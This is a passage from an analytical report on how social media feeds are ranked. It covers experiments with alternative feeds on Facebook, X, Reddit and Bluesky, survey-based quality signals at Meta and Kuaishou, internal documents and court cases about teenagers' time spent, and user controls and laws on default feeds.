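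A fall in viewing time could mean that people miss the toxic posts, or that they find it easier to leave without them. To tell these apart, the hiding trial's researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. They showed some people more toxic posts than others, and recorded whether people clicked to see the comments. They also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts in a later task. Someone who finds the posts unpleasant should ask for more.

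People who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments. Judging by the prices people asked, some toxic posts made them worse off and others didn't. A post can therefore attract more clicks while making people worse off, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts for content that appeals to the impulsive self. The student might open the comments under an angry political clip more often than under a friendly one, but ask for £3 to read twenty more angry posts and only £2 to read twenty friendly ones.

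A price is better evidence than an ordinary survey answer because it measures how much people dislike the posts. But the price was for reading a set of similar posts as a paid task, which may feel quite different from scrolling past one toxic post among thirty others. The mixed result doesn't support the claim that hiding all toxic posts makes users better off, but it does mean that a platform can't treat the 9 per cent drop in viewing time as a loss to its users.

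### Five new feeds on three platforms

The longest of these trials compared five alternative feeds at once. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might improve relations between groups. Three of the tested algorithms came from this competition, and the team chose the other two. A browser extension applied them to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American adults from September 2024 to February 2025. The final sample was 9,386 people, including 2,729 whose feeds were left unchanged for comparison.

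Two of the feeds only reordered posts and comments. One raised those that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and respect, and the other also lowered those that contained insults, threats or moral outrage. On average, posts moved by about 30 per cent of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

The other three feeds brought in new posts. One replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that challenge stereotypes about the parties, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. The last added news from 95 reliable outlets on subjects the user already saw, up to 15 per cent of the feed.

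The table shows the change in minutes a day on each platform, compared with people whose feeds stayed the same. The experience index combines four questions about each platform: whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they thought was bad for the world. A negative score on the index means worse experiences. The last two columns are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty.

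| New feed | Facebook | X | Reddit | Experience | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.025 | −0.015 |
| Constructive up, toxic down | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | −0.016 | −0.042* |
| Challenges to stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | −0.064* | −0.020 |
| Posts both parties would like | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.010 | −0.011 |
| Reliable news added | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.068* | −0.044* |

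These minute counts are small because the extension recorded only desktop use, which averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and under 2 on Reddit. The second feed lowered desktop time on Facebook by 7 per cent and raised it on X by 16 per cent. The feed of posts that both parties would like lowered desktop time on X by 17 per cent.

Stray and colleagues give overall figures of −0.37 minutes for Facebook, +0.32 for X and −0.20 for Reddit. But these almost exactly match their combined results for the first two feeds, and the increase on X is well above the average of the five separate results. The figures for each feed are therefore a safer guide.

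They argue that the rise on X shows that a platform's ranking is not always the best one for business. If X's algorithm already maximised the time people spent on the site, reordering its posts could not increase it. A rise would mean that X could serve society better and also make more profit.

Another explanation is that people moved from Facebook to X, since the new feeds changed both platforms at once. The data give this some support. Time on Facebook barely fell among participants who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the change, though it should have fallen for them too if the new ranking had simply made Facebook less absorbing. The second feed changed total time across the three platforms by less than 1 per cent.

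### Which changes cost engagement

| Change | Where and how long | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 election | Lower |
| Chronological feed | X, seven weeks | 0.06 standard deviations lower, possibly by chance |
| Extreme and frequent posters turned down | Bluesky, eight weeks | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |
| Hostile political posts moved down | X, one week | Slightly lower in the published version |
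| Toxic posts hidden | Facebook, X and YouTube, six weeks | 9 per cent less time on Facebook |
| Five prosocial feeds | Facebook, X and Reddit, up to five months | Mostly lower on Facebook and higher on X |

Changing the feed reduced use most consistently on Facebook. People used it less with a chronological feed, without toxic posts, and with four of the five prosocial feeds, although one of those four drops could be due to chance. Facebook's ranking may be closer than other platforms' to the most engaging one possible, so almost any change makes it less engaging.

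On X, the effect on time spent depended on the new ranking. Four of the five prosocial feeds increased it, two of them significantly, while the other reduced it by about a sixth. That feed drew its replacement posts from a single pool shared by all users, with no personalisation, which may be why people lost interest. But the feed that challenged stereotypes also relied largely on a shared pool, and it increased time spent. A ranking aim doesn't seem to have a fixed effect on time spent that a company could know before adopting it.

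When time spent fell, it usually fell by less than a tenth. The second prosocial feed reduced time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day per user. Such a loss may be acceptable to users but not to a company that sells advertising to billions of people, which would not regard 7 per cent of viewing time as small.

These measurements could exaggerate the losses because the extension only records activity in a desktop browser. If the student disliked her new feed and switched to her phone, which still showed the old one, the researchers would count lost time even though she was still using the platform. If a company changed the feed on every device, she would have no old version to switch to.

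### Whether users noticed or liked the change

Most people don't seem to notice when someone reorders their feed. In the trial that moved hostile posts on X, 74 per cent of participants said the extension had not affected their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. This makes it less likely that people reported less anger just to please the researchers. It also means that a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that users prefer a new ranking.

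The prosocial feeds show that changing a feed can affect people's experience without making them leave. The feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes worsened the experience index by nearly 0.07 standard deviations, which is a very small effect. If answers followed a bell curve, a random person with one of these feeds would report a better experience than someone with an ordinary feed about 48 times in 100, instead of the 50 expected if the feeds had no effect. Still, all five new feeds were meant to be an improvement, and none made reported experiences better.

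Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often negative, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts came from accounts participants hadn't chosen to follow. The timing may also have mattered, since across all five feeds, experiences got worse mainly among Democrats, whose candidate lost the election during the trial.

None of the five feeds changed wellbeing, measured by how often people said they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. The combined estimate is close to zero, and its margin of error rules out an average change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. Questions in the feed about feeling angry, sad or disgusted that day also showed no effect, but people answered them only about 2,300 times.

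Ranking may still affect wellbeing. The researchers designed these feeds to improve political relations and inform people, so they left diet videos and idealised bodies largely alone. None of the feeds limited repeated posts on distressing themes, which mattered most to the young people in the UK interviews. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) reports that the team behind the X trial is now working on rankings meant to improve mental health.

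### What users asked for and what researchers chose

These trials measure many outcomes that few users request. People tell pollsters they want less outrage and more accurate posts, but they rarely ask for a feed that makes them like the other party more. Researchers chose that outcome because they consider hostility between parties a danger to democracy. They may be right, but a feed that reduces this hostility doesn't necessarily give users what they want.

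| Outcome | Who wanted it | What the trials found |
|---|---|---|
| Less hostile content | Users and researchers | Large reductions were possible on X and Bluesky |
| Feeling less angry while scrolling | Users and researchers | Lower in one trial on X, no change with the prosocial feeds |
| Enjoyment or better experiences | Users | Higher on Bluesky after the election, slightly worse with two prosocial feeds |
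| Learning from reliable news | Users and researchers | No gain in knowledge from added news |
| Warmer feelings towards the other party | Mainly researchers | Small improvements in two trials |

The prosocial feeds reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations on average. People felt about 40 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other on a 100-point scale, and the feeds narrowed this gap by about 1.5 points. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which even fewer users would ask for than a smaller gap.

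The two aims can also conflict. Adding reliable news reduced polarisation more than any other change, but it worsened people's experiences the most. The feed that ranked constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower reduced polarisation almost as much, with no significant effect on experiences. Of the five feeds, it comes closest to serving both aims, although it reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit.

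When researchers added up to 15 per cent more news from reliable sources, on subjects that participants already saw, participants didn't do better on questions about recent events and reported slightly worse experiences. This conflicts with a literal reading of surveys in which people say that accurate and educational posts should spread. Participants may have wanted accuracy in the posts they already read, not extra news in the middle of an election. They may also have wanted other kinds of educational posts, such as the physics explainer. The survey answers may instead have described what people think others should read.

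These field experiments lasted for weeks, but none let participants choose what the new ranking aimed for. The feed-building experiments did let people choose values, but lasted only minutes or days. A trial could combine the two by letting people set their own value weights, applying those weights to the feeds of half the participants for several months, and then letting everyone choose between the new feed and the old one. The share who chose the new feed would be better evidence of what people want than viewing time or survey answers.

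### What the trials can say about adolescents

Stray et al. and Piccardi et al. recruited only adults, and no participants under 18 appear in the accounts of the other trials. Some 18- and 19-year-olds may have taken part, but no results were reported separately for them.

Extending the findings to younger users would be risky, both because of their age and because the browser extensions reordered posts on desktop computers, while adolescents mostly use phone apps. Stray and colleagues' extension also left videos and photos without text in place because the classifiers couldn't process them, so it might have moved very few posts on a feed like TikTok's.

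Adolescents may also respond differently to the same change. The adults in these trials spent only slightly less time on the platform when hostile political posts disappeared from their feeds, but a 14-year-old whose feed is mainly comedy, friends and appearance might not notice that change. A limit on repeated diet videos could raise or lower her viewing time and mood far more.

Changing one person's feed also leaves everyone else's behaviour unchanged. If every student in a school had the new ranking, creators would have less reason to make extreme videos, and friends would have fewer of them to pass on. The benefits could be larger than any of these trials measured. The drop in engagement could also change, since a student who found her feed duller could no longer compare it with a friend's livelier one.

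## Platforms' own tests and internal documents

A platform can change the feeds of millions of people, on every device, for years, while researchers with browser extensions can change the feeds of only a few thousand volunteers for a few months. A platform's own tests are therefore the best evidence of what it would gain or lose by ranking for something other than engagement. But companies choose which results to publish, and much of the rest has come out only through leaks and lawsuits.

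### How a survey answer becomes part of the score

Facebook asks some randomly chosen users about a video they have just seen in Reels, its short-video feed: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how the company turns these answers into a quality signal for everyone:

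1. Meta reweights the answers to correct for the kinds of people who seldom respond, and converts each one to a yes or a no.
2. It trains a small model to predict the yes or no. The inputs include predictions that the main ranking model already makes, such as the chance of a like.
3. The small model estimates the chance of a yes for each video a user might see, even if that user has never answered a survey.
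4. A high estimate gives the video a "modest boost" in the ranking, and a low one moves it down.

Meta previously used a rule of thumb to guess users' interests, and users agreed that about 48 per cent of the videos it picked matched theirs. The new model raised this to 63 per cent. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.8 per cent, and engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

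Users' stated preferences agree with Meta's goals here, partly because Meta asked about interests, and the answers improve personalisation. An extreme diet video may match the student's interests very well, and nothing in this survey would lower its ranking. Meta could follow the same four steps but ask how a video left her feeling, though engagement might then fall.

### Why surveys often change the order very little

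Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, attaches a survey to about 0.5 per cent of video views, and users click on fewer than 2 per cent of those surveys, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). Together, these rates imply fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views.

If the student watched 200 videos a day on such a platform, she would see one survey a day and answer about one every 50 days. The platform could learn almost nothing about her taste from seven answers a year. But with a billion views a day across all users, it could collect up to 100,000 answers daily, so it learns from everyone's answers and applies the result to her.

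Predictions of users' survey answers are often weak. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a review that grew out of a workshop with platform staff, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) write that one platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. That means the predictions account for about 4 per cent of the variation in answers. A well-calibrated model with a correlation this low makes predictions close to the average. For example, if 60 per cent of all answers are "yes, this was worth my time", roughly two thirds of the model's predicted chances of a yes will fall between 50 and 70 per cent.

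The table uses made-up predictions in that range for the student's five posts. It adds them to the engagement scores from the earlier example, first with a weight of 0.2 and then 2.

| Post | Engagement score | Predicted "worth my time" | Total, weight 0.2 | Total, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 0.90 | 60% | 1.02 | 2.10 |
| Angry political clip | 0.73 | 50% | 0.83 | 1.73 |
| Extreme diet video | 0.57 | 50% | 0.67 | 1.57 |
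| Friend's news | 0.47 | 70% | 0.61 | 1.87 |
| Physics explainer | 0.30 | 70% | 0.44 | 1.70 |

With the small weight, the order of the posts stays the same. The physics explainer started 0.27 behind the diet video and gains only 0.04 on it, so it needs a weight above 1.35 to overtake. With a weight of 2, the friend's news moves up to second and the diet video drops to last.

Giving a weak prediction a large weight also produces many mistakes, so companies have reason to be cautious. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta test that adjusted only the clearest cases. A video got a fixed bonus if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76 per cent, and a penalty if it was below 38 per cent. Videos in between kept their engagement scores. That rule would not have moved any of the student's five posts.

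### Which question the company asks

Asking users adds information that behavioural data lacks. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people predict their own film ratings better than recommender systems do, because they know something about the particular film that is missing from the data. However, what a platform learns depends on which questions the company chooses to ask.

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The questions were whether the video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Without the survey answers, Meta's model correctly predicted whether a person would come back the next day 78 per cent of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83 per cent. Adding either of the other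 answers made no significant difference.

A company that wants return visits therefore has a good reason to ask users how likely they are to come back, but a user who wants her time well spent would rather be asked whether a video was worth her time. The student could truthfully say that she is very likely to come back for more diet videos and that the last one wasn't worth her time. The two answers tend to go together (their correlation was 0.63 when the researchers compared users' averages for the same type of content), but the exceptions probably include the videos that people regret.

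When Meta added the answer to the question about returning to its ranking for 14 days, visits per user rose by only about 0.03 per cent. Taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6 per cent and reported content by 1.4 per cent. Reducing unwanted posts without reducing visits is worthwhile, even if the company gained very little.

Kuaishou asks more simply, "Are you satisfied with this video?" In week-long tests in two parts of its app, its new model raised the share of satisfied answers by 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, and watch time by about half a per cent in each. Kuaishou puts the question only to people who have watched for at least seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it doesn't survey those who swipe away at once.

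Satisfaction and engagement rose together in all of these published tests, but that probably happens less often than the tests suggest. Platforms would be less likely to launch a change that made people happier but shortened their visits, or to publish a paper about it.

The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube got around this with a survey whose options ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of good in between. People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion.

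### Short-term losses and later gains

The workshop behind the review brought together 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute, along with former employees of an eighth platform. Four of the review's ten authors worked at Pinterest or LinkedIn, and a fifth, Jeff Allen, had worked at Facebook. The review is unusually informative because they had seen tests that outsiders can't see. But readers have to take many findings on trust, since the review often attributes them only to "multiple platforms". Its authors openly favour wider use of quality signals.

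They nevertheless conclude that engagement ranking benefits the companies. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site was down 3 per cent after ten days and still falling. In the 2020 election trial, time fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. The normal feeds in these comparisons used quality signals as well as engagement predictions, so quality signals may explain part of the difference.

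Cunningham and colleagues also found that quality signals often increase retention, meaning how reliably people keep coming back, although engagement may fall first. Their clearest public examples follow the same users, or similar groups, over time:

| Change | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by watch time as well as clicks (2012) | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered, then rose, within about three months |
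| Facebook removes many quality signals for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |

YouTube's test demoted trashy videos, while Facebook's removed checks on clickbait and on sites stuffed with advertisements, but the results fit the same pattern. Facebook users became more active for a while, then less. Platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. After a test that short, YouTube would have rejected the demotion, and Facebook might have dropped its checks.

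Ranking for what users value may not always increase engagement, even in the long term. Clickbait disappoints people almost as soon as they open it, which gives them a reason to lose trust in the feed. An angry political clip may deliver what it promises, so it may not cause the same loss of trust. The YouTube result also comes from one of the company's own executives, and nobody has published a comparable set of long-running tests that failed.

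In 2024 the review found no clear public evidence that using surveys in ranking improves retention, though several platforms said privately that some of their survey models were correlated with retention. Meta has since reported improvements from both of its surveys, but Bakhshi and colleagues caution that a next-day measure and a 14-day test can't establish longer-run value to users. The prosocial feeds that Stray and colleagues ran for up to five months had mixed effects on time spent, so the case for a delayed reward still depends mostly on the older examples.

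The review's findings on wellbeing are less encouraging. Ranking changes usually moved broad measures of wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, and the later prosocial trial found no larger effect. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent but left general wellbeing unchanged. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". For example, a platform can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but it is much harder to make teenagers feel better about life.

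An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. A 1 per cent change across all users might be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of them. Researchers working on YouTube's recommendations looked at the 5 per cent of users who saw the most "unhealthy" content, and tried to reduce it for those users. Looking at the users who see the most diet videos would be a better test of a limit on them than measuring the mood of the average viewer, who may hardly see any.

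### Two attempts at Facebook

In 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions". This aim was similar to something people say they value, which is contact with friends and family. But Facebook measured these interactions by engagement, counting comments, shares and reactions, and bitter arguments also produce plenty of those.

Users reported little improvement under Facebook's new ranking. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent compared with a random group kept on the old ranking. Later tests with large samples found little or no significant change in whether people were satisfied with the feed or thought it relevant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing. In 2021 Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, which fits Germano and colleagues'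 argument for treating politics differently from other subjects.

The second attempt started from a 2020 survey in which Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. The posts that reached the most people were more likely than average to be rated bad. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that the company had trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and had demoted those posts. This reduced objectionable content, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker demotion, which left more of the objectionable posts in place but did not reduce visits, and Facebook approved it.

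This is the clearest documented case of a company measuring a conflict between what users said and how often they returned, then adjusting the value weight until the conflict disappeared. It doesn't prove that the stronger version would have reduced visits permanently, and YouTube's watch time also fell before it recovered.

Former employees have said that Facebook chose the question because the answers correlated with the company's existing measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook was partly using users' opinions to justify demotions it already wanted to make.

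Other signals had smaller effects. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent. Facebook also found that comments which appealed to a politically mixed audience tended to be of higher quality, so a platform can use that appeal as a signal of quality without surveying users. In 2022 it trained a model on negative feedback, such as taps on the X in a post's corner. People gave such feedback only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive reactions, but the model reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent and raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 per cent.

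These cases describe how Facebook worked in the past. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, the company now narrows the choice to about 10 to 100 reels, predicts which ones the user will find most relevant and valuable, and sorts them by score. The page doesn't give the weights behind the scores, so outsiders can't tell how much a predicted survey answer counts relative to a predicted minute of viewing.

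### Goals for time spent

A company can optimise for time spent at several levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish company-wide targets, six- to twelve-month team goals, the measures used to decide whether a feature launches, and the weights in the ranking formula. A company that removes time spent from one level may keep it at the others. This distinction matters for the lawsuits that US school districts, states and individuals have brought over harm to young users, because Meta's main reply concerns team goals.

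*Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) sets out several school districts' case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. It quotes a message about Mark Zuckerberg "suggesting that teen time spent be our top goal in 2017", which was raised in the questioning of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. It also cites an internal estimate that people who joined Facebook at 13 were each worth about $350 to the company over time, more than those who joined later in their teens, because they stayed longer. A 2024 document calls recruiting new teenagers "mission critical" for Instagram.

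The filing goes further and alleges that Meta knowingly sacrificed safety to win teenagers back, but this is the lawyers' interpretation. The lawyers also chose the quotations, so a damning message shows what one employee thought but doesn't show how many colleagues agreed.

According to CNN's Clare Duffy, the same filing claims that YouTube staff described driving more frequent daily use as "not well-aligned with" efforts to improve digital wellbeing. The filing also quotes an internal TikTok report that said minors lack the mental capacity to control their screen time.

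More documents emerged at the Los Angeles trial in early 2026. One from 2022 listed "milestones" for Instagram, with average use rising from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 in 2026. KQ2, a local television station, reported that Mosseri had written of a personal "stretch goal" to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes documents with goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg replied that he didn't remember the context of an email more than ten years old.

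Zuckerberg's broader defence was that Meta had decided to stop setting goals for time spent and focus on usefulness instead, as Huamani and Ortutay reported. He said time spent was a way to measure Instagram against its competitors and, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*, disputed the plaintiff's claims about the benchmarks. Most of the documents about time spent came from 2017 or 2018, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, which gives his defence some support. But in a 2022 performance review, Mosseri still described his main aim as keeping Instagram culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens".

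The 46-minute figure is a forecast rather than an instruction, and a team without a time goal may still work on a feed that rewards viewing time. The documents are good evidence that time spent, particularly by teenagers, remained a measure of success at Instagram into 2022. They are weaker evidence about any particular ranking weight. In its 2026 account of its Reels survey, Meta judges the new model partly by retention and engagement, so return visits still count.

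Mosseri told the Los Angeles court that decisions which profit Meta but harm people's wellbeing are bad for the company in the long run. A finding in a 2023 Instagram presentation supports him. Of the teenagers surveyed, 56 per cent said they found it difficult to manage their time on social media, and those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts this for a feed that has become too hard to put down. Meta therefore has a commercial reason to help such users, although it may earn more from those who stay than it loses from those who leave.

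### What courts have decided

The presentation appears in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in the case that 29 states brought against Meta. The order also quotes an employee's worry that focusing on increasing visits "incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". Under questioning before the trial, Zuckerberg agreed that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

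Meta argued that its public denials could not be false because social media addiction is not an established diagnosis. It also argued that some employees' beliefs did not prove that its executives knew the denials were false. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a jury should hear the dispute. At that stage a judge must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side opposing the motion, so the ruling is not a finding that Meta designed its platforms to be addictive.

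At the trial of the states' claims in August 2026, Meta's lawyers denied the accusations and tried to show that the company knew the risks of overuse and had addressed them. Mosseri conceded that fewer teenagers than he had hoped used a 2021 feature meant to help them regulate their time (NPR, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*, 2026). Meta agreed to settle the next day, before a jury reached a verdict, on terms that include changes to teenagers' feeds. In a statement, it called a safe and productive experience for teenagers "an absolute imperative" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

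The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their products to be hard to put down and were legally responsible for the harm this did to the plaintiff, who was 20 by the time of the trial. It awarded $6 million, according to Claims Journal (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The companies' lawyers had argued that she turned to social media to cope with problems that began elsewhere, and Meta pointed to medical records describing a turbulent home life. In March, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta, but that case concerned online predators, and better ranking of posts would do little to stop them. The Los Angeles verdict is more relevant to feeds, but it covers one person's experience of whole products, and the award doesn't show how much of the harm the jury attributed to ranking rather than to features such as endless scrolling.

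## User controls and legal defaults now in operation

While these cases were in court, Meta and its rivals were adding settings that let users adjust what the ranking algorithm shows them. Most work by topic, so the student can ask for more physics but has few ways to ask for a feed that upsets her less or ends. Lawmakers and regulators have focused more on defaults, meaning the feed and time limits that apply to someone who never opens the settings.

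### Topic settings and written requests

In 2020 TikTok told users that the best way to shape the For You page was to "simply use and enjoy the app". Platforms now offer more direct methods. Instagram's Your Algorithm shows users the topics Instagram has inferred from their activity and lets them remove or add topics. Instagram was still rolling it out in June 2026, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*. The company was also considering easier ways to open it, such as dragging down the home screen or tapping a panel between two Reels. Mosseri warned that some of these ideas "might not work", and Hutchinson noted that they left some of users' biggest requests unmet.

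Since October 2026, Facebook users have been able to use a version of the same tool to say what they like in their own words. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that changes apply to both the main feed and Reels and take effect at once. Facebook is also adding follow-up questions after a user taps "interested" or "not interested". These would let a student who rejects an angry clip about school funding explain that she objects to the tone, not the subject.

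Threads, Meta's rival to X, first let users adjust their feeds through public requests. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes a tool for temporarily seeing more or less of a topic, such as a live basketball game or a television series the user hasn't finished. Other people can repost a request to try it on their own feeds. In June 2026 Threads added a private version, Your Algo, for users in the US, Canada, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Privacy matters because a teenager who publicly asks for fewer diet videos tells her followers something she may not want them to know.

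Each Your Algo request lasts one, three or seven days, according to Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026). These periods suit short-term interests such as a basketball game, but someone recovering from an eating disorder who wanted a lasting change to their feed would have to renew the request at least once a week.

Facebook's "Show less" button also has a temporary effect. It lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, which doesn't give the size of the change. Once the effect wore off, diet videos would return to their old places in the student's feed unless her behaviour had changed.

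TikTok users can move sliders to see more or less of a topic, or reset the feed, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* The newsletter also describes YouTube's Your Custom Feed, which adjusts recommendations to a written request. A reset clears an old problem from the feed, but it also clears harmless interests, such as guitar clips.

Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the controls on the five platforms most popular with American teenagers (YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook) for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group. Moy found nine common types of control but described them as quite limited, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*. The controls also vary widely between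 platforms, so one that a teenager uses in one app may be missing from another.

### Learning, distress and an end to scrolling

| Control | More learning | Less distress | An end to scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic settings on Instagram, Facebook and TikTok | Yes, by subject | Only if the user can name the subject | No |
| Written requests on Facebook, Threads and YouTube | Yes | Perhaps, if the system can recognise what the user means | No |
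| Feed reset on TikTok | No | For a while | No |
| Facebook's feed of followed accounts | Only from those accounts | Fewer posts from strangers | Perhaps, once the user has caught up |
| Daily time limits | No | No | Yes |

A request for physics brings more posts about physics, whether or not they are correct. None of the settings in the table lets a user ask for accuracy. The nearest substitute is to choose the sources. Meta's *User Control* says people can build a custom feed on Threads from selected topics or specific people, so the student could fill one with physics teachers she trusts, if she already knows who they are.

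Distressing posts are harder to filter by topic. Removing "dieting", for example, would leave the idealised bodies in posts about travel and food. In a written request, the student could ask not to see posts that make her feel bad about her body. The platform would then have to recognise those posts, and the ones that affect her may not affect anyone else. These tools also don't let her limit how often a subject appears, for example to one war video an hour.

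Only time limits directly address users' wish to stop scrolling. Meta lists a daily limit and a sleep mode among its controls, but these work separately from the ranking. A student can use Your Algorithm to make her feed more absorbing, then rely on the daily limit to help her stop scrolling.

Companies have a commercial reason to prefer topic settings to timers. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers for each view, while Facebook and X more often charge for actions such as clicking a link. A video platform loses views immediately when a user ends a session early, but a better choice of topics may increase them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre that campaigns for better feed design, reports that companies often tie employees' performance measures and incentives to engagement. A team with such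 targets would have much more reason to promote a topic menu than a timer.

### How many people use the controls, and whether they work

Little public evidence shows how many people use the newest controls. When Meta announced Your Algo, it gave the number of monthly Threads users but not the number who had tried Dear Algo. MTM found that 94 per cent of regular users had done something to manage their feeds, but this figure counts any action at all. Larger changes seem less common. Before Gauthier and colleagues' trial, 24 per cent of participants used X's chronological feed, and Mosseri has conceded that a tool for limiting time reached fewer teenagers than he had hoped.

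Evidence on how the controls affect a feed is also scarce. Moy, quoted by the Annenberg School for Communication, wrote that "there is little understanding of how these platforms label content" or of how the tools change what people see. The labels matter because a topic setting can affect only posts the platform has labelled with that topic.

Suppose that 12 of every 100 videos in the student's feed are about extreme diets, but the platform has labelled only eight of them as dieting and the rest as cooking or fitness. If she removes the topic, eight disappear and four remain. She can't see which videos were removed, so she may decide that the setting does nothing, although it has removed two thirds of what she wanted to avoid. If she then watches the other four to the end, the algorithm may also show her more cooking and fitness videos like them. Both effects could help explain why many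 adolescents say that "not interested" buttons don't work.

A model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute would require platforms to offer users a clear way to state their preferences and to take "all reasonable steps" to make their output consistent with those preferences, according to the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion. The newsletter describes Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act as a similar but narrower law that requires accessible controls and limits optimisation that ignores users' preferences.

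A duty like this needs a measure of compliance. If the student asks for fewer diet videos and the number falls only from 12 in every 100 to 11, few people would call the feed consistent with her request. A regulator could require companies to publish how much of a topic remains a month after users ask for less of it, using independent topic labels rather than their own.

### Laws on the default feed

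Laws and proposals differ in whether they give users another option or change what happens when they do nothing.

| Rule | Effect on ranking | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms must offer a feed that doesn't use profiling | Binding on the first such platforms since August 2023 |
| EU guidance on minors | Platforms should give under-18s' explicit choices priority over their behaviour | Published in July 2025, advisory |
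| Australian plan | Users would have to opt in to algorithmic ranking | Not yet law when the government set it out in September 2026 |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s get no feed based on their personal data unless a parent agrees | Signed in 2024, takes effect 180 days after the state issues final rules |
| California's SB 976 | Much the same as New York's | Signed in 2024; an appeals court declined to block the feed rules in September 2025 |

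Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The EU rule leaves the profiled feed as the default and lets the platform design the alternative. Snapchat, for example, lets EU users opt out of personalisation in its video sections, Spotlight and Discover.

A feed can rank posts by engagement without profiling users. A feed ordered by general popularity would comply with the rule requiring an option without profiling, but it would still reward posts that provoke people. A chronological feed of followed accounts would also comply, but it would leave out useful posts from other accounts, such as a physics explainer.

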